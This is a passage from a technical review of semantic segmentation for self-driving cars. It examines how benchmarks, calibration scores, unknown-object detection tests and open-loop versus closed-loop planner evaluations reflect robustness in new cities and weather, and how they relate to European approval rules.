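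In their comparison, scores again depended heavily on the network. On Cityscapes, the best methods scored just under 49% with a ResNet-101 and ordinary ImageNet pretraining, 62.0% with a SegFormer backbone, and 71.8% with DINOv2. Among ResNet-101 methods, the average over Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas rose by only 0.9 points between early 2023 and the best later method.

The value of real source images has also changed. The table compares an older and a newer method trained on each source.

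| Method | Labelled source | BDD100K | Mapillary Vistas |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNet | GTA5 | 35.2 | 40.3 |
| RobustNet | Cityscapes | 50.7 | 58.6 |
| SIFR | GTA5 | 62.5 | 72.0 |
| SIFR | Cityscapes | 67.6 | 78.5 |

Cityscapes has about an eighth as many images as the game, but training on it instead raised RobustNet's scores by 15 to 18 points and SIFR's by only 5 to 7. SIFR's foundation model has already learned what real roads and cars look like from its pretraining, so it depends less on the source dataset. The gain that remains may come from real lighting, real street layouts or labelling rules closer to those of the test sets.

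Training on GTA5 and testing on Cityscapes is a poor measure of how a model handles a change of city or weather. The main difference between the two datasets is that one contains computer graphics and the other photographs, and the test images always show German streets in daylight and decent weather. A model can score well on this test and still do very badly in other conditions. LASA, trained on GTA5, scores 55.9% on Cityscapes but 23.7% on ACDC's night images.

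The GTA5-to-Cityscapes test can even give the wrong ranking. Causal-Tune scores 0.2 points below Rein on that test, but beats it by 4.8 points in snow when trained on Cityscapes. SIFR leads MFuser by 0.1 points from GTA5 to Cityscapes, but by 2.0 points from Cityscapes to BDD100K. HeuSCM's method of choosing classes added 0.2 points to each of two older methods in the GTA5 test, too little to predict its effect in bad weather.

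### What counts as unseen

CLIP and DINOv2 were very probably pretrained on images that include snowy streets, so a high score on ACDC doesn't show that a network can learn about snow from sunny streets. Researchers could test this by pretraining two otherwise identical models, one without street scenes, and comparing their losses.

A second doubt concerns how researchers choose their settings. Bai and colleagues tried four token counts in SIFR and compared them on BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas, the same datasets they use to report its final performance. The average of the two scores was 73.0% with 64 tokens, the number they chose, and 72.0% with 128. SBGen, the next-best method in their table, averages just under 72.0%. Changing this one setting can therefore shift the average by about as much as SIFR's whole lead, and chance differences between training runs could be of similar size.

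ACDC allows a stricter procedure because it has separate validation and test images. Wang and colleagues compared versions of HeuSCM on the validation images and also reported results on the test images. This guards against tuning to particular images, but both sets come from the same camera and region. A team preparing for a new city would have no labelled local images for choosing between 64 and 128 tokens, so it would have to use whichever number had worked best elsewhere.

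## Whether models know when they are likely to be wrong

The mIoU counts a wrong label the same way however confident the model was, but that confidence matters when driving. Suppose a network labels a pedestrian in fog as "road". If its confidence is 55%, the planning software can slow the car or check the lidar first, but a confidence of 99% gives the software no reason to do either. Confidence that is too low is also a problem, because the car will brake unnecessarily on clear road.

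### Confidence and calibration

The softmax function turns a network's class scores z at a pixel into probabilities that add up to 100%:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

A model's confidence is usually the highest probability it gives to any class. If road scores 5, sidewalk 3 and terrain 0, and the other classes score too low to matter, the label is "road" with a confidence of 88%.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that labels with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It is the difference between average confidence and accuracy within each group of pixels with similar confidence, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. Suppose a model labels 600 pixels with 95% confidence and gets 90% right, and labels another 400 with 70% confidence and gets 50% right. The differences are 5 and 20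 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 percentage points.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful warnings. The model in this example is right on 74% of pixels. If it gave every pixel a confidence of 74%, its ECE would be zero, but the confidences wouldn't distinguish wrong pixels from right ones. Researchers therefore also use a ranking measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct pixel has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidences at random would give an AUROC of about 50%.

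Developers can change a model's calibration without changing the labels it predicts. Dividing all the scores by 2 before the softmax lowers the confidence in the road example from 88% to 69%, but "road" still comes first. Developers can choose this divisor, called the temperature, to fit a set of labelled images. A temperature that suits clear German streets may be wrong for snow, and checking that requires labelled images of snow.

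### Unreadable pixels in ACDC

ACDC has its own score for confidence, which builds on its two-stage labelling. Sakaridis and colleagues treat a pixel as unreadable if its label changed in the second stage, when the annotators could consult a clear-weather photograph. Models supply a confidence map along with their labels, and the evaluation flags every pixel whose confidence is below a threshold. It then extends the IoU formula:

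UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

TI counts flagged pixels that are unreadable, and FI counts flagged pixels that are readable. Flagging a readable pixel lowers the score even if its label was right. The final score, AUIoU, averages the scores at confidence thresholds from 0 to 1. A model with 100% confidence everywhere flags nothing, so its AUIoU equals its ordinary mIoU.

The table shows the 2021 results for DeepLabv3+, in percent. Each single-condition column is for a network trained on that condition, and the last column is for one trained on all four.

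| Confidence | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% everywhere | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 | 70.0 |
| Softmax | 66.4 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| Perfect knowledge of unreadable pixels | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 73.3 |

Using softmax confidence scored 2.2 points lower than assigning full confidence to every pixel. Knowing exactly which pixels were unreadable would have added 3.3 points overall and 7.9 at night. The pattern was the same for RefineNet. For the older DeepLabv2, softmax confidence also lowered the score slightly overall, but raised it by half a point at night.

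This can happen even when the confidence values rank the pixels perfectly. Suppose a model labels 92 readable pixels correctly with 90% confidence and 8 unreadable pixels wrongly with 60% confidence. Thresholds below 0.6 flag no pixels and give a score of 92%. Thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 flag only the 8 wrong pixels and give 100%. Thresholds above 0.9 flag every pixel, including the 92 correct ones, and give 8%. The average over all thresholds is 86%, which is 6 points lower than the model would score with full confidence in every pixel. Raising the 90% values to 100% would lift the average to 95%.

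Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that softmax is a poor measure of confidence. The example suggests only that softmax values were often too low on readable pixels for this score. They may still have been lower on unreadable pixels. A network the team trained to detect unreadable areas directly scored 52.0%, compared with 53.0% for constant confidence. All these networks were trained on ACDC, so the results are weak evidence about how a model trained on Cityscapes behaves when it first encounters a snowstorm.

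### Objects outside the 19 classes

Softmax divides 100% among the known classes, so a network with 19 outputs gives a cow on the road one of 19 wrong labels. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a tiger that a network labelled "person" with high confidence. Tests of this problem require an anomaly score for every pixel, and the simplest score is 100% minus the network's confidence in its label.

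The main measure is average precision, which is high if the pixels with the highest anomaly scores belong to unknown objects. Random scores get an average precision equal to the share of unknown pixels, often well below 1%. The second measure, FPR95, is the share of normal pixels flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of unknown pixels. Even a low FPR95 can mean many false alarms. In the real images of Fishyscapes, unknown objects cover about 0.23% of the picture and normal surroundings 81%. At an FPR95 of 1%, a 2-megapixel image would have about 17,000 normal pixels wrongly flagged and 4,600 unknown pixels correctly flagged.

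For *Lost and Found* (2016), Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues placed 37 types of obstacle, such as pallets and tires, on German streets. They filmed 112 sequences with nearly the same stereo camera as Cityscapes and labelled 2,104 frames. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) places the recordings in the Stuttgart area. The obstacles are new to a Cityscapes model, and Blum and colleagues note that the scenery is very different too, with small residential streets, industrial areas and big parking lots. The original test scored methods that find obstacles from stereo geometry. It measured the share of obstacle pixels they found, and how much of each object they covered at a given number of false alarms per frame. The best method covered about 40% of each object on average, with three false alarms per frame.

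Fishyscapes adapts these recordings for Cityscapes-trained networks. Blum and colleagues labelled the surroundings as well as the obstacles, and removed sequences in which the obstacle was a child or a bicycle, since Cityscapes contains both. They released 100 images and kept 275 hidden. A second part, Fishyscapes Static, pastes animals, sofas and other objects into Cityscapes validation images. For a third part, the team planned to paste in new objects from the web every three months, so that developers couldn't tune their methods to a fixed set.

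When objects are pasted into images, a method may detect the editing instead of the object. One of the 2019 methods scored an average precision of 78.9% on the March web images and 41.9% on the June ones, after the team made the pasted objects blend in better. The objects had also changed, but the score of a simple classifier for "none of the classes" rose slightly over the same period.

For *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) collected real images for two tests instead of pasting objects into existing ones. The anomaly test has 100 web photographs from around the world, each of a different scene, and counts anything that fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes as an anomaly. The obstacle test has 327 images from Germany and Switzerland, with objects such as stuffed toys and tree stumps, and scores only the road area. The labels are secret. The team recommends, but doesn't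 require, building methods on a network trained on Cityscapes.

The table gives average precision in percent. The first two columns of results come from Chan and colleagues, who removed children and bicycles from the original Lost and Found test.

| Test | Softmax confidence | Best in the 2021 comparison | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, filtered | 30.1 | 83.0 | 71.5 (SAM 2 with depth, 2026) |
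| Fishyscapes, real images | 5.6 | 64.9 | 93.6 (PixOOD, 2026) |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 28.0 | 85.5 | 96.6 (LARAD, 2026) |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 15.7 | 85.1 | 95.3 (MultiShiftSeg, 2024) |

The last three recent results come from a comparison in *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026). *LARAD* lists Fishyscapes among the public benchmarks, so the Fishyscapes scores there probably come from the 100 public images, which developers can use for tuning. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports a similar 93.1% on Fishyscapes.

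The apparent step back on Lost and Found comes from a method with a different aim. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, use SAM 2, a general segmentation model, without further training. SAM 2 outlines the road, and the method treats areas where its confidence in "road" is low as possible obstacles. A depth network then helps discard flat areas such as manhole covers. The method's FPR95 of 3.2% is lower than that of any method in the 2021 comparison. But on the anomaly photographs it scored only 14.6%, half of softmax's score, because many of those objects aren't on the road.

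The leading methods are specialized too. PixOOD, which compares each pixel's features with typical features of the known classes, scored only 68.9% on the anomaly photographs. LARAD leads on those photographs but reached 77.8% on Fishyscapes, with an FPR95 of 11.6%, which Mu and colleagues attribute to the many tiny, isolated obstacles. LARAD's training images include objects cut from COCO, which contains many animals. An "unknown" object in these tests is therefore one outside the Cityscapes classes, and the detector may well have trained on similar objects. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 92.8% on the anomaly photographs without such training.

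Pixel scores also overstate how well these methods find objects, since one large cow can outweigh dozens of small boxes. Chan and colleagues therefore score objects as well. Their F1 score is twice the number of objects found, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the missed objects and the false alarms. They average it over different overlap requirements. The best method of 2021 scored 85.5% on anomaly pixels but only 34.5% on this measure. At a required overlap of 50%, it missed 115 of the 262 objects and raised 421 false alarms. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports F1 scores of 48.7% for anomalies and 70.1% for obstacles, still far below the best pixel scores.

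Unknown objects are harder to detect in a new place because unfamiliar surroundings can look like unknown objects too. Blum and colleagues found many false alarms where the scenery differed from Cityscapes. Chan and colleagues report that methods based on the statistics of Cityscapes images usually performed worse under such shifts, especially on unfamiliar road surfaces. *LARAD* still flags distant mountains as unknown objects in one image.

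Few results cover unknown objects in severe weather. Chan and colleagues have 85 additional images taken at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but left them out of their experiments because the shift was large. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticizes existing tests for this kind of gap and proposes a benchmark, ComsAmy, with varied weather and more complex scenes.

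### The BRAVO challenge

The 2024 BRAVO challenge tested the same models on accuracy, calibration and the detection of unknown objects. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly 100 submissions. Teams in the first track could train only on Cityscapes, although they could start from a network pretrained on other images. *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024) describes Cityscapes as geographically limited.

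The BRAVO test combined ACDC and SegmentMeIfYouCan with four sets of Cityscapes validation images, altered to add raindrops on the lens, light flares, new backgrounds or artificial objects of 26 unknown types. One score combined mIoU with ECE, AUROC and other measures of confidence. Another measured how well low confidence identified unknown objects. The BRAVO index was the harmonic mean of the two, which is lower than the ordinary average when the scores differ. One entry scored 66.3 and 22.5, for an index of 33.6 instead of the ordinary average of 44.4.

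A team from Eindhoven University of Technology won with 77.9. The runner-up scored 61.2 and a SegFormer-B5 baseline scored 47.1. The winners took the foundation model DINOv2, added a single linear layer to produce the labels, and trained the whole network on Cityscapes. They measured confidence with plain softmax, which had done so badly in 2019 and 2021, and reached an average precision of 81.7% on unknown objects. A small network with ordinary ImageNet pretraining and a similar setup reached 30.0%, while a DINOv2 network of the same size reached 58.9%. Much of the earlier failure therefore seems to come from the networks' features rather than from softmax itself.

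### Do accuracy and reliable confidence improve together?

A model can do well on both accuracy and confidence and on detecting unknown objects, but doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on the other. Across the BRAVO submissions, the correlation between the combined accuracy-and-confidence score and the unknown-object score was −0.05. Comparisons between individual models are more informative, because the submissions included very different designs and many were variants of one another. The table gives results in percent, except for the unknown-object score, which runs from 0 to 100. Lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better.

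| Model | mIoU | ECE | AUROC | Unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 large, linear layer (winner) | 76.7 | 2.0 | 91.4 | 88.1 |
| DINOv2 giant, linear layer | 77.6 | 1.8 | 92.3 | 83.4 |
| DINOv2 giant, Mask2Former decoder | 78.2 | 5.0 | 87.9 | 92.1 |
| DINOv2 small, linear layer | 66.5 | 2.5 | 91.8 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet-pretrained small, linear layer | 44.9 | 1.7 | 89.2 | 47.6 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 73.9 | 52.7 | 92.5 | 58.2 |
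| SegFormer-B5 | 67.4 | 30.7 | 77.2 | 49.2 |

The small DINOv2 network and SegFormer-B5 are about equally accurate, but their expected calibration errors (ECE) differ by 28 points. Between the two small networks, broader pretraining raised mIoU by 21.6 points and the score on unknown objects by 23 points, but it hardly affected calibration, which was already good.

Replacing the linear layer of the giant DINOv2 with a Mask2Former decoder slightly raised mIoU and clearly improved the detection of unknown objects, but it made the network's mistakes on known classes harder to detect. A threshold that accepts 95% of the correctly classified pixels also accepts 38% of the misclassified ones with the linear layer and 64% with the Mask2Former decoder.

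The ensemble is one of the best models at ranking its predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, but its calibration is among the worst. Overconfidence can't raise expected calibration error (ECE) above the share of wrong pixels, which is probably far below 50% for a model with an mIoU of 73.9%. The ensemble's confidence must therefore be much too low on most pixels, which rescaling could largely correct.

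More varied training data didn't solve the problem either. A second track allowed seven driving datasets, and its best index was only 62.6, though the Eindhoven team isn't among its listed entries. When the PixOOD team added BDD100K images to the training data for one version of its method, the combined score for accuracy and confidence rose from 46.1 to 52.3, while the unknown-object score fell from 83.5 to 72.7. The team also trained on smaller image sections, which may have contributed to these changes.

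The low ECE of the DINOv2 models is encouraging, since all the images used to measure it differ from ordinary Cityscapes scenes. The winners applied no calibration technique and can't explain why the values are so low. Each ECE value is also an average over several test sets, so a model with an ECE of 2% could have a much higher ECE on one of them, such as ACDC's night images.

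## What tests of whole driving systems in new cities add

A model whose mIoU drops 20 points in a new city labels more pixels wrongly there. An engineer can't tell from the drop alone whether the car would still brake for a pedestrian, because that also depends on which pixels are wrong and how the planner, the software that chooses the car's path, uses them.

### Why the link between mIoU and driving is loose

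The 500 Cityscapes validation images contain about 15 million pixels of people, judging by the average number and size of people in the dataset. A pedestrian far down the street might cover 800 of them. If an otherwise perfect model missed that pedestrian, its mIoU would fall by about 0.0003 points. Cars don't have to steer around the sky, but mislabelling it at night lowered one Cityscapes-trained network's mIoU on ACDC by 4.8 points.

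The direction of a detection error also affects safety, and *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe errors from unsafe ones. If the software places the rear of a stopped truck 2 m too close, the car stops early, but if it places the rear 2 m too far away, the car may hit the truck. Most detection scores treat these two errors alike.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by how much its mistakes change a planner's output. They generated scenes in which their score and the standard ones conflicted, and people agreed with the new score 79% of the time.

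A later experiment favoured the standard scores. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested 16 detectors as part of a driving system in the CARLA simulator. Mean average precision correlated strongly with driving performance. The nuScenes Detection Score, which also counts errors in properties such as a box's size and position, predicted it even better, and the planner-based scores did clearly worse. These findings are compatible because people judged individual scenes, while the simulator experiment compared whole detectors. The better detectors probably make fewer mistakes of every kind, including dangerous ones. The correlation may be weaker when a single detector moves from sun to snow and starts to make different mistakes.

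*Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (2020) compared driving policies that used segmentation maps as input. With a segmentation model trained on 6,400 finely labelled images and 14 classes, the policy succeeded in 50% of its drives. With a model trained on 1,600 coarsely labelled images and six classes, it succeeded in 58%, although labelling had taken about 50 hours instead of 7,500. The second model had no labels for eight of the 14 classes, so it would have done badly on an ordinary mIoU test. The number of images, the classes and the type of labels all changed at once, so the comparison can't show which change mattered, but the policy didn't need most of the detail that mIoU measures.

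Some planners make little use of perception results. *SafeDrive* (2026), which presents a planner of the same name, reports a test with different perception networks and planning methods. The perception outputs of DiffusionDrive, an existing planner, had no direct influence on the path it chose, whereas SafeDrive planned safer paths when given better perception. A gain in mIoU could therefore improve driving with some planners but not others.

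### Good plans and good driving

Testing the planner directly avoids this problem but raises another. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path from recorded images, and software scores the path without anything following it. In a closed-loop test, the car or a simulator follows the path, and the next image depends on where it led. Researchers use open-loop tests widely because they need far fewer resources.

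Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with the same prediction error on recorded data could drive very differently. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, examined the same question for newer systems, using published results to compare open-loop scores with the driving score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator.

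| Open-loop measure | Systems | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the recorded path | 7 | −0.36 |
| Overall NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress along the route | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 8 | 0.71 |
| Avoiding collisions | 8 | 0.45 |

With a useful error measure, smaller errors should go with better driving, giving a correlation near −1. The seven pairs of numbers that Wang and colleagues print actually give about −0.14, but with so few systems, neither value differs reliably from zero.

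The NAVSIM score, which worked much better, rates the planned path by its consequences:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC stands for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, DAC for staying within the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. The other terms are multiplied by NC and DAC, so a path that leads into another car scores zero however comfortable it is.

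SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight systems but ranked only fifth on the driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving. That is doubtful, because the version of the driving score they used for this comparison counts slow driving separately. Nearly all the systems also scored between 98% and 99% on collisions, so the collision scores barely distinguish them.

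### A planner and a detector on a new vehicle

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, moved published models to new vehicles and tested a planner on 13.2 km of downtown driving. They first converted the images to look as if the planner's original camera had taken them. They then trained the planner in several ways and tested it in closed loop on 90 four-second events, using a video generator to supply the camera images.

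| Version of the planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success (%) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.698 | 82.2 | 4.4 |
| Trained to imitate local drivers | 0.784 | 84.4 | 7.8 |
| Then rewarded for good plans | 0.809 | 78.1 | 12.2 |
| Instead rewarded for good driving | 0.785 | 95.2 | 1.9 |

The version with the highest-scoring plans drove worst. The car follows only the first half second or so of each plan before making a new one, and in the version rewarded for good plans, that first part was on average 0.70 m/s faster than the car's current speed. Seven new plans in four seconds could therefore add almost 5 m/s. The open-loop score was barely affected by this error because it rates the whole path. When Zhu and colleagues made the start of recorded human paths 1 m/s faster, the score changed by less than 0.001.

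Their remedy keeps the recorded images but updates the car's speed and position according to the planner's decisions. It rewards the resulting drive and discourages speed changes outside the range of human drivers.

The drop from 82.2% to 78.1% is only about four events, and the published planner had failed half the events in open loop. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the training on NAVSIM's public data, rewarding good plans raised closed-loop success slightly, from 88.3% to 89.6%. Better plans can therefore accompany worse driving, but do not always do so.

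The move also affected perception. On a new vehicle with five cameras, a published detector had a mean average precision of only 0.041 for vehicles. Converting the images to the original camera's geometry raised it to 0.200, and correcting for camera height raised it to 0.207. The detector had learned from images taken twice a second, but the new vehicle recorded ten a second. Restoring the half-second steps in the detector's memory raised the score to 0.420. These corrections required no retraining or local labels, so much of the apparent failure in the new place came from a mismatch with the new equipment.

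### Planners that move between cities

Only two of the three 2026 studies that test planners in new places include European streets, and one of those uses them only for a small extra test.

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated planner that receives the positions of nearby vehicles and road edges directly, as if the car had a perfect vision system. They trained it on human driving in Boston and ran it in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left.

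| Training | Success in Singapore (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating drivers in Boston | 42.3 |
| Imitating drivers in Singapore | 55.5 |
| Boston, then practice on Singapore maps | 87.3 to 94.3 |

The Boston-trained planner failed in 57.7% of the Singapore scenarios even though its input was correct. It left the road in 36.0% of scenarios and hit another vehicle in 3.9%, with some failures involving both, and it ran out of time in 20.5%. No segmentation score could have predicted these failures. In one example of the reverse transfer, a car using a Singapore-trained planner kept to the left in Boston and met another car head-on after 3.6 seconds.

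The change of city explains only part of the failure rate, though. A planner trained by the same method on 3,200 scenarios from Singapore itself reached only 55.5%, about 13 points more than the one trained elsewhere. The rest of the shortfall comes largely from imitation working poorly with so little data.

The third version was trained in a simulator built from Singapore's lane maps, speed limits and traffic density, without recordings of local drivers. Copies of the planner drove all the cars. Each copy earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road, and a further penalty kept its behaviour close to that of the original Boston drivers. The same kind of training on Boston scenarios helped much less in Singapore, so the local map matters as well as the extra training. Wang and colleagues warn that their simulator leaves out perception, detailed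 vehicle dynamics and many local customs, and they don't present the planner as ready for the road.

In *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three vision-language models, which process images and text together, to predict a car's path over the next three seconds from camera images recorded in Boston. When tested in Singapore, the models predicted paths that were on average 4.5 to 5.0 m from the recorded ones, about 2.6 to 2.9 m farther than in Boston. The study did not compare them with a model trained in Singapore, so some of the difference may be because the Singapore recordings were harder to predict.

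To see whether the images caused the errors, Cui and colleagues took 200 frames each from Boston and Singapore and used one model's own vision network to find the most similar pair across the two cities. Both views show a three-lane road by an office park, with the car moving at 7 to 8 m/s. The planner's final position was off by 0.90 m in Boston and 4.18 m in Singapore. This is only one pair, and similar views may still require different driving.

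When the models also received figures such as the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead as text, replacing every camera image with plain grey barely changed their error. They had learned to plan from the figures instead of the images. After Cui and colleagues removed the figures and supplied three frames in a row, grey images raised the error by 172% to 442%, though another table in the paper puts the increase for one of these models at only 18%. Better segmentation would not help a planner that relies only on the figures.

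Their repair method finds the network layers where the two cities differ most and adapts them. For the smallest model, it reduced the error in Singapore from 4.51 m to 4.25 m, but the gap between the cities grew from 2.55 m to 3.15 m because the error in Boston fell even more. Another method shrank the gap to 1.65 m but more than doubled the error in Singapore, to 9.66 m, so a small gap does not guarantee good planning in either city.

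Cui and colleagues also ran the smallest Boston-trained model on 100 difficult scenarios from Germany. The average error was 14.95 m without adaptation and 13.85 m with their method. Without adaptation, it was 7.19 m at 35 intersections and 42.85 m in five night scenes. A car at 50 km/h covers 42 m in three seconds, so the night scenes probably include highway driving, where misjudging speed adds many more metres of error. Because the scenarios differ from the Boston data in country, camera, difficulty and probably speed, the test can't isolate how hard German streets are for a model trained in Boston.

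In *ScenePilot-4K*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) cover a much wider area, using 3,847 hours of online driving videos from 63 countries and regions. They trained a vision-language model on 200,000 Chinese samples and tested it on 100,000 from each of four other regions. The table gives the model's scores out of 100, where higher is better. For comparison, the last row shows a version of the same model trained and tested on samples from all regions.

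| Training and test region | Scene understanding | Spatial perception | Planning | Choice of manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China to Europe | 87.4 | 73.9 | 57.6 | 12.7 |
| China to Japan and South Korea | 86.0 | 73.7 | 57.4 | 12.8 |
| China to United States | 87.3 | 74.6 | 59.7 | 11.7 |
| China to other countries | 85.4 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 12.7 |
| Worldwide to worldwide | 89.2 | 74.5 | 51.2 | 29.5 |

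Wang and colleagues conclude that scene understanding transfers well and that planning suffers most. The overall planning scores don't support this, since the model trained only in China did better abroad than the worldwide model did on its own test. The Chinese model also has no score in China, so we don't know how much worse it does abroad. The scores for choosing a manoeuvre, which are one part of the planning score, are better evidence for the conclusion. The worldwide model scored 29.5 and the Chinese one about 12.

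They report the same pattern for a model trained in countries that drive on the right and tested in countries that drive on the left. It scored 89.2 on scene understanding and 75.1 on spatial perception, close to the worldwide model's scores, but the change affected planning more strongly.

High scores for scene understanding also call for some caution, because a larger model from the same Qwen family wrote the reference descriptions and risk ratings. The test therefore partly measures whether two related models agree. Other software estimated the cars' paths from the videos. The whole benchmark is open-loop, and its planning scores have the weakness that Zhu and colleagues found on their test vehicle.

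### Automated driving in European cities

Companies are taking their cars to new countries. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, announced in October 2025 that it would expand to London. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) gives early 2026 as the expected start. In Tokyo, Waymo began with human drivers, who collected local data in 2025. The British developer Wayve published an account of driving in 500 cities the same year. Wang and colleagues, who studied the move from Boston to Singapore, conclude that a large model can drive in a new city without local examples if the city resembles its training data, but still needs them where traffic is very different.

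These are company plans and accounts, which don't measure performance. Wang and colleagues do cite measurements for Waymo, including a comparison of its crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo's cars drove those miles in the United States, so the result is weak evidence about London, where cars drive on the left and follow different signs.

In *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) propose adapting driving systems country by country. They would train a general driving model further with a reward model for each country, which reflects local law and customs, such as how readily drivers give way to pedestrians. A second round of training would fit the result to a particular vehicle and its sensors. They present only a design, with no test results. Adapting by country suits traffic rules, which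 change abruptly at borders, but is less suited to snow and narrow streets, which don't follow borders.

### Approval rules and the choice of test data

The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, date from August 2022 and don't cover London. They require a manufacturer to define the operational design domain, the places, roads, weather and light in which the vehicle is meant to drive. The vehicle must detect when it reaches the limits of that domain and, if necessary, bring itself to a safe stop. The assessment covers the manufacturer's safety case and physical tests, and simulation counts only if the manufacturer shows that it is credible.

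The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when low sun hides a cyclist from a camera that is working as designed. Developers who follow it search for such triggering conditions, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and reduce the risk from those they know. Ullrich and colleagues argue that this approach needs rethinking for systems that learn from data, and that the search must continue as long as the vehicles are in use.

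Neither document sets a minimum mIoU. A developer has to show that the test data match the operational design domain, and a high score on Cityscapes' daytime images supports only a small part of that case.

Kroth and colleagues, writing in October 2026, turn the operational design domain into a plan for recording data. Their work concerns trucks and trams and isn't an approval procedure, but the method would suit cars too:

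1. List the situations the vehicle must handle, such as turning at a narrow intersection.
2. Break each one down into roads, roadside structures, temporary changes, moving objects, weather and digital information, and add the vehicle's own properties.
3. Take the GPS tracks of existing datasets and look up on OpenStreetMap, a public map, what the recording cars drove past.
4. Plan new recordings where the required features are missing, check the results and repeat.

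The map shows 33 roundabouts open to trucks and 49 tram crossings within 10 km of the centre of Darmstadt. The nuScenes recordings from Boston and Singapore include four roundabouts, and TruckScenes, which a truck recorded in Bavaria, includes ten. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because the Darmstadt count covers everything on the map, while the other two cover only what the vehicles drove through. Some intersections in the Darmstadt area join two roads about 2.5 m wide, slightly less than the 2.55 m maximum width of a European truck.

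A map can guide a recording car to a roundabout, but Kroth and colleagues rate moving objects, such as cyclists, and temporary changes, such as roadworks, as hard to plan for. A weather service gives only a rough idea of the conditions on a street. Kroth and colleagues left out datasets from before 2020, including Cityscapes. The Cityscapes recording car also logged GPS positions, so anyone with the data could run the same search and count the roundabouts and tram crossings in the images used to score models for ten years.
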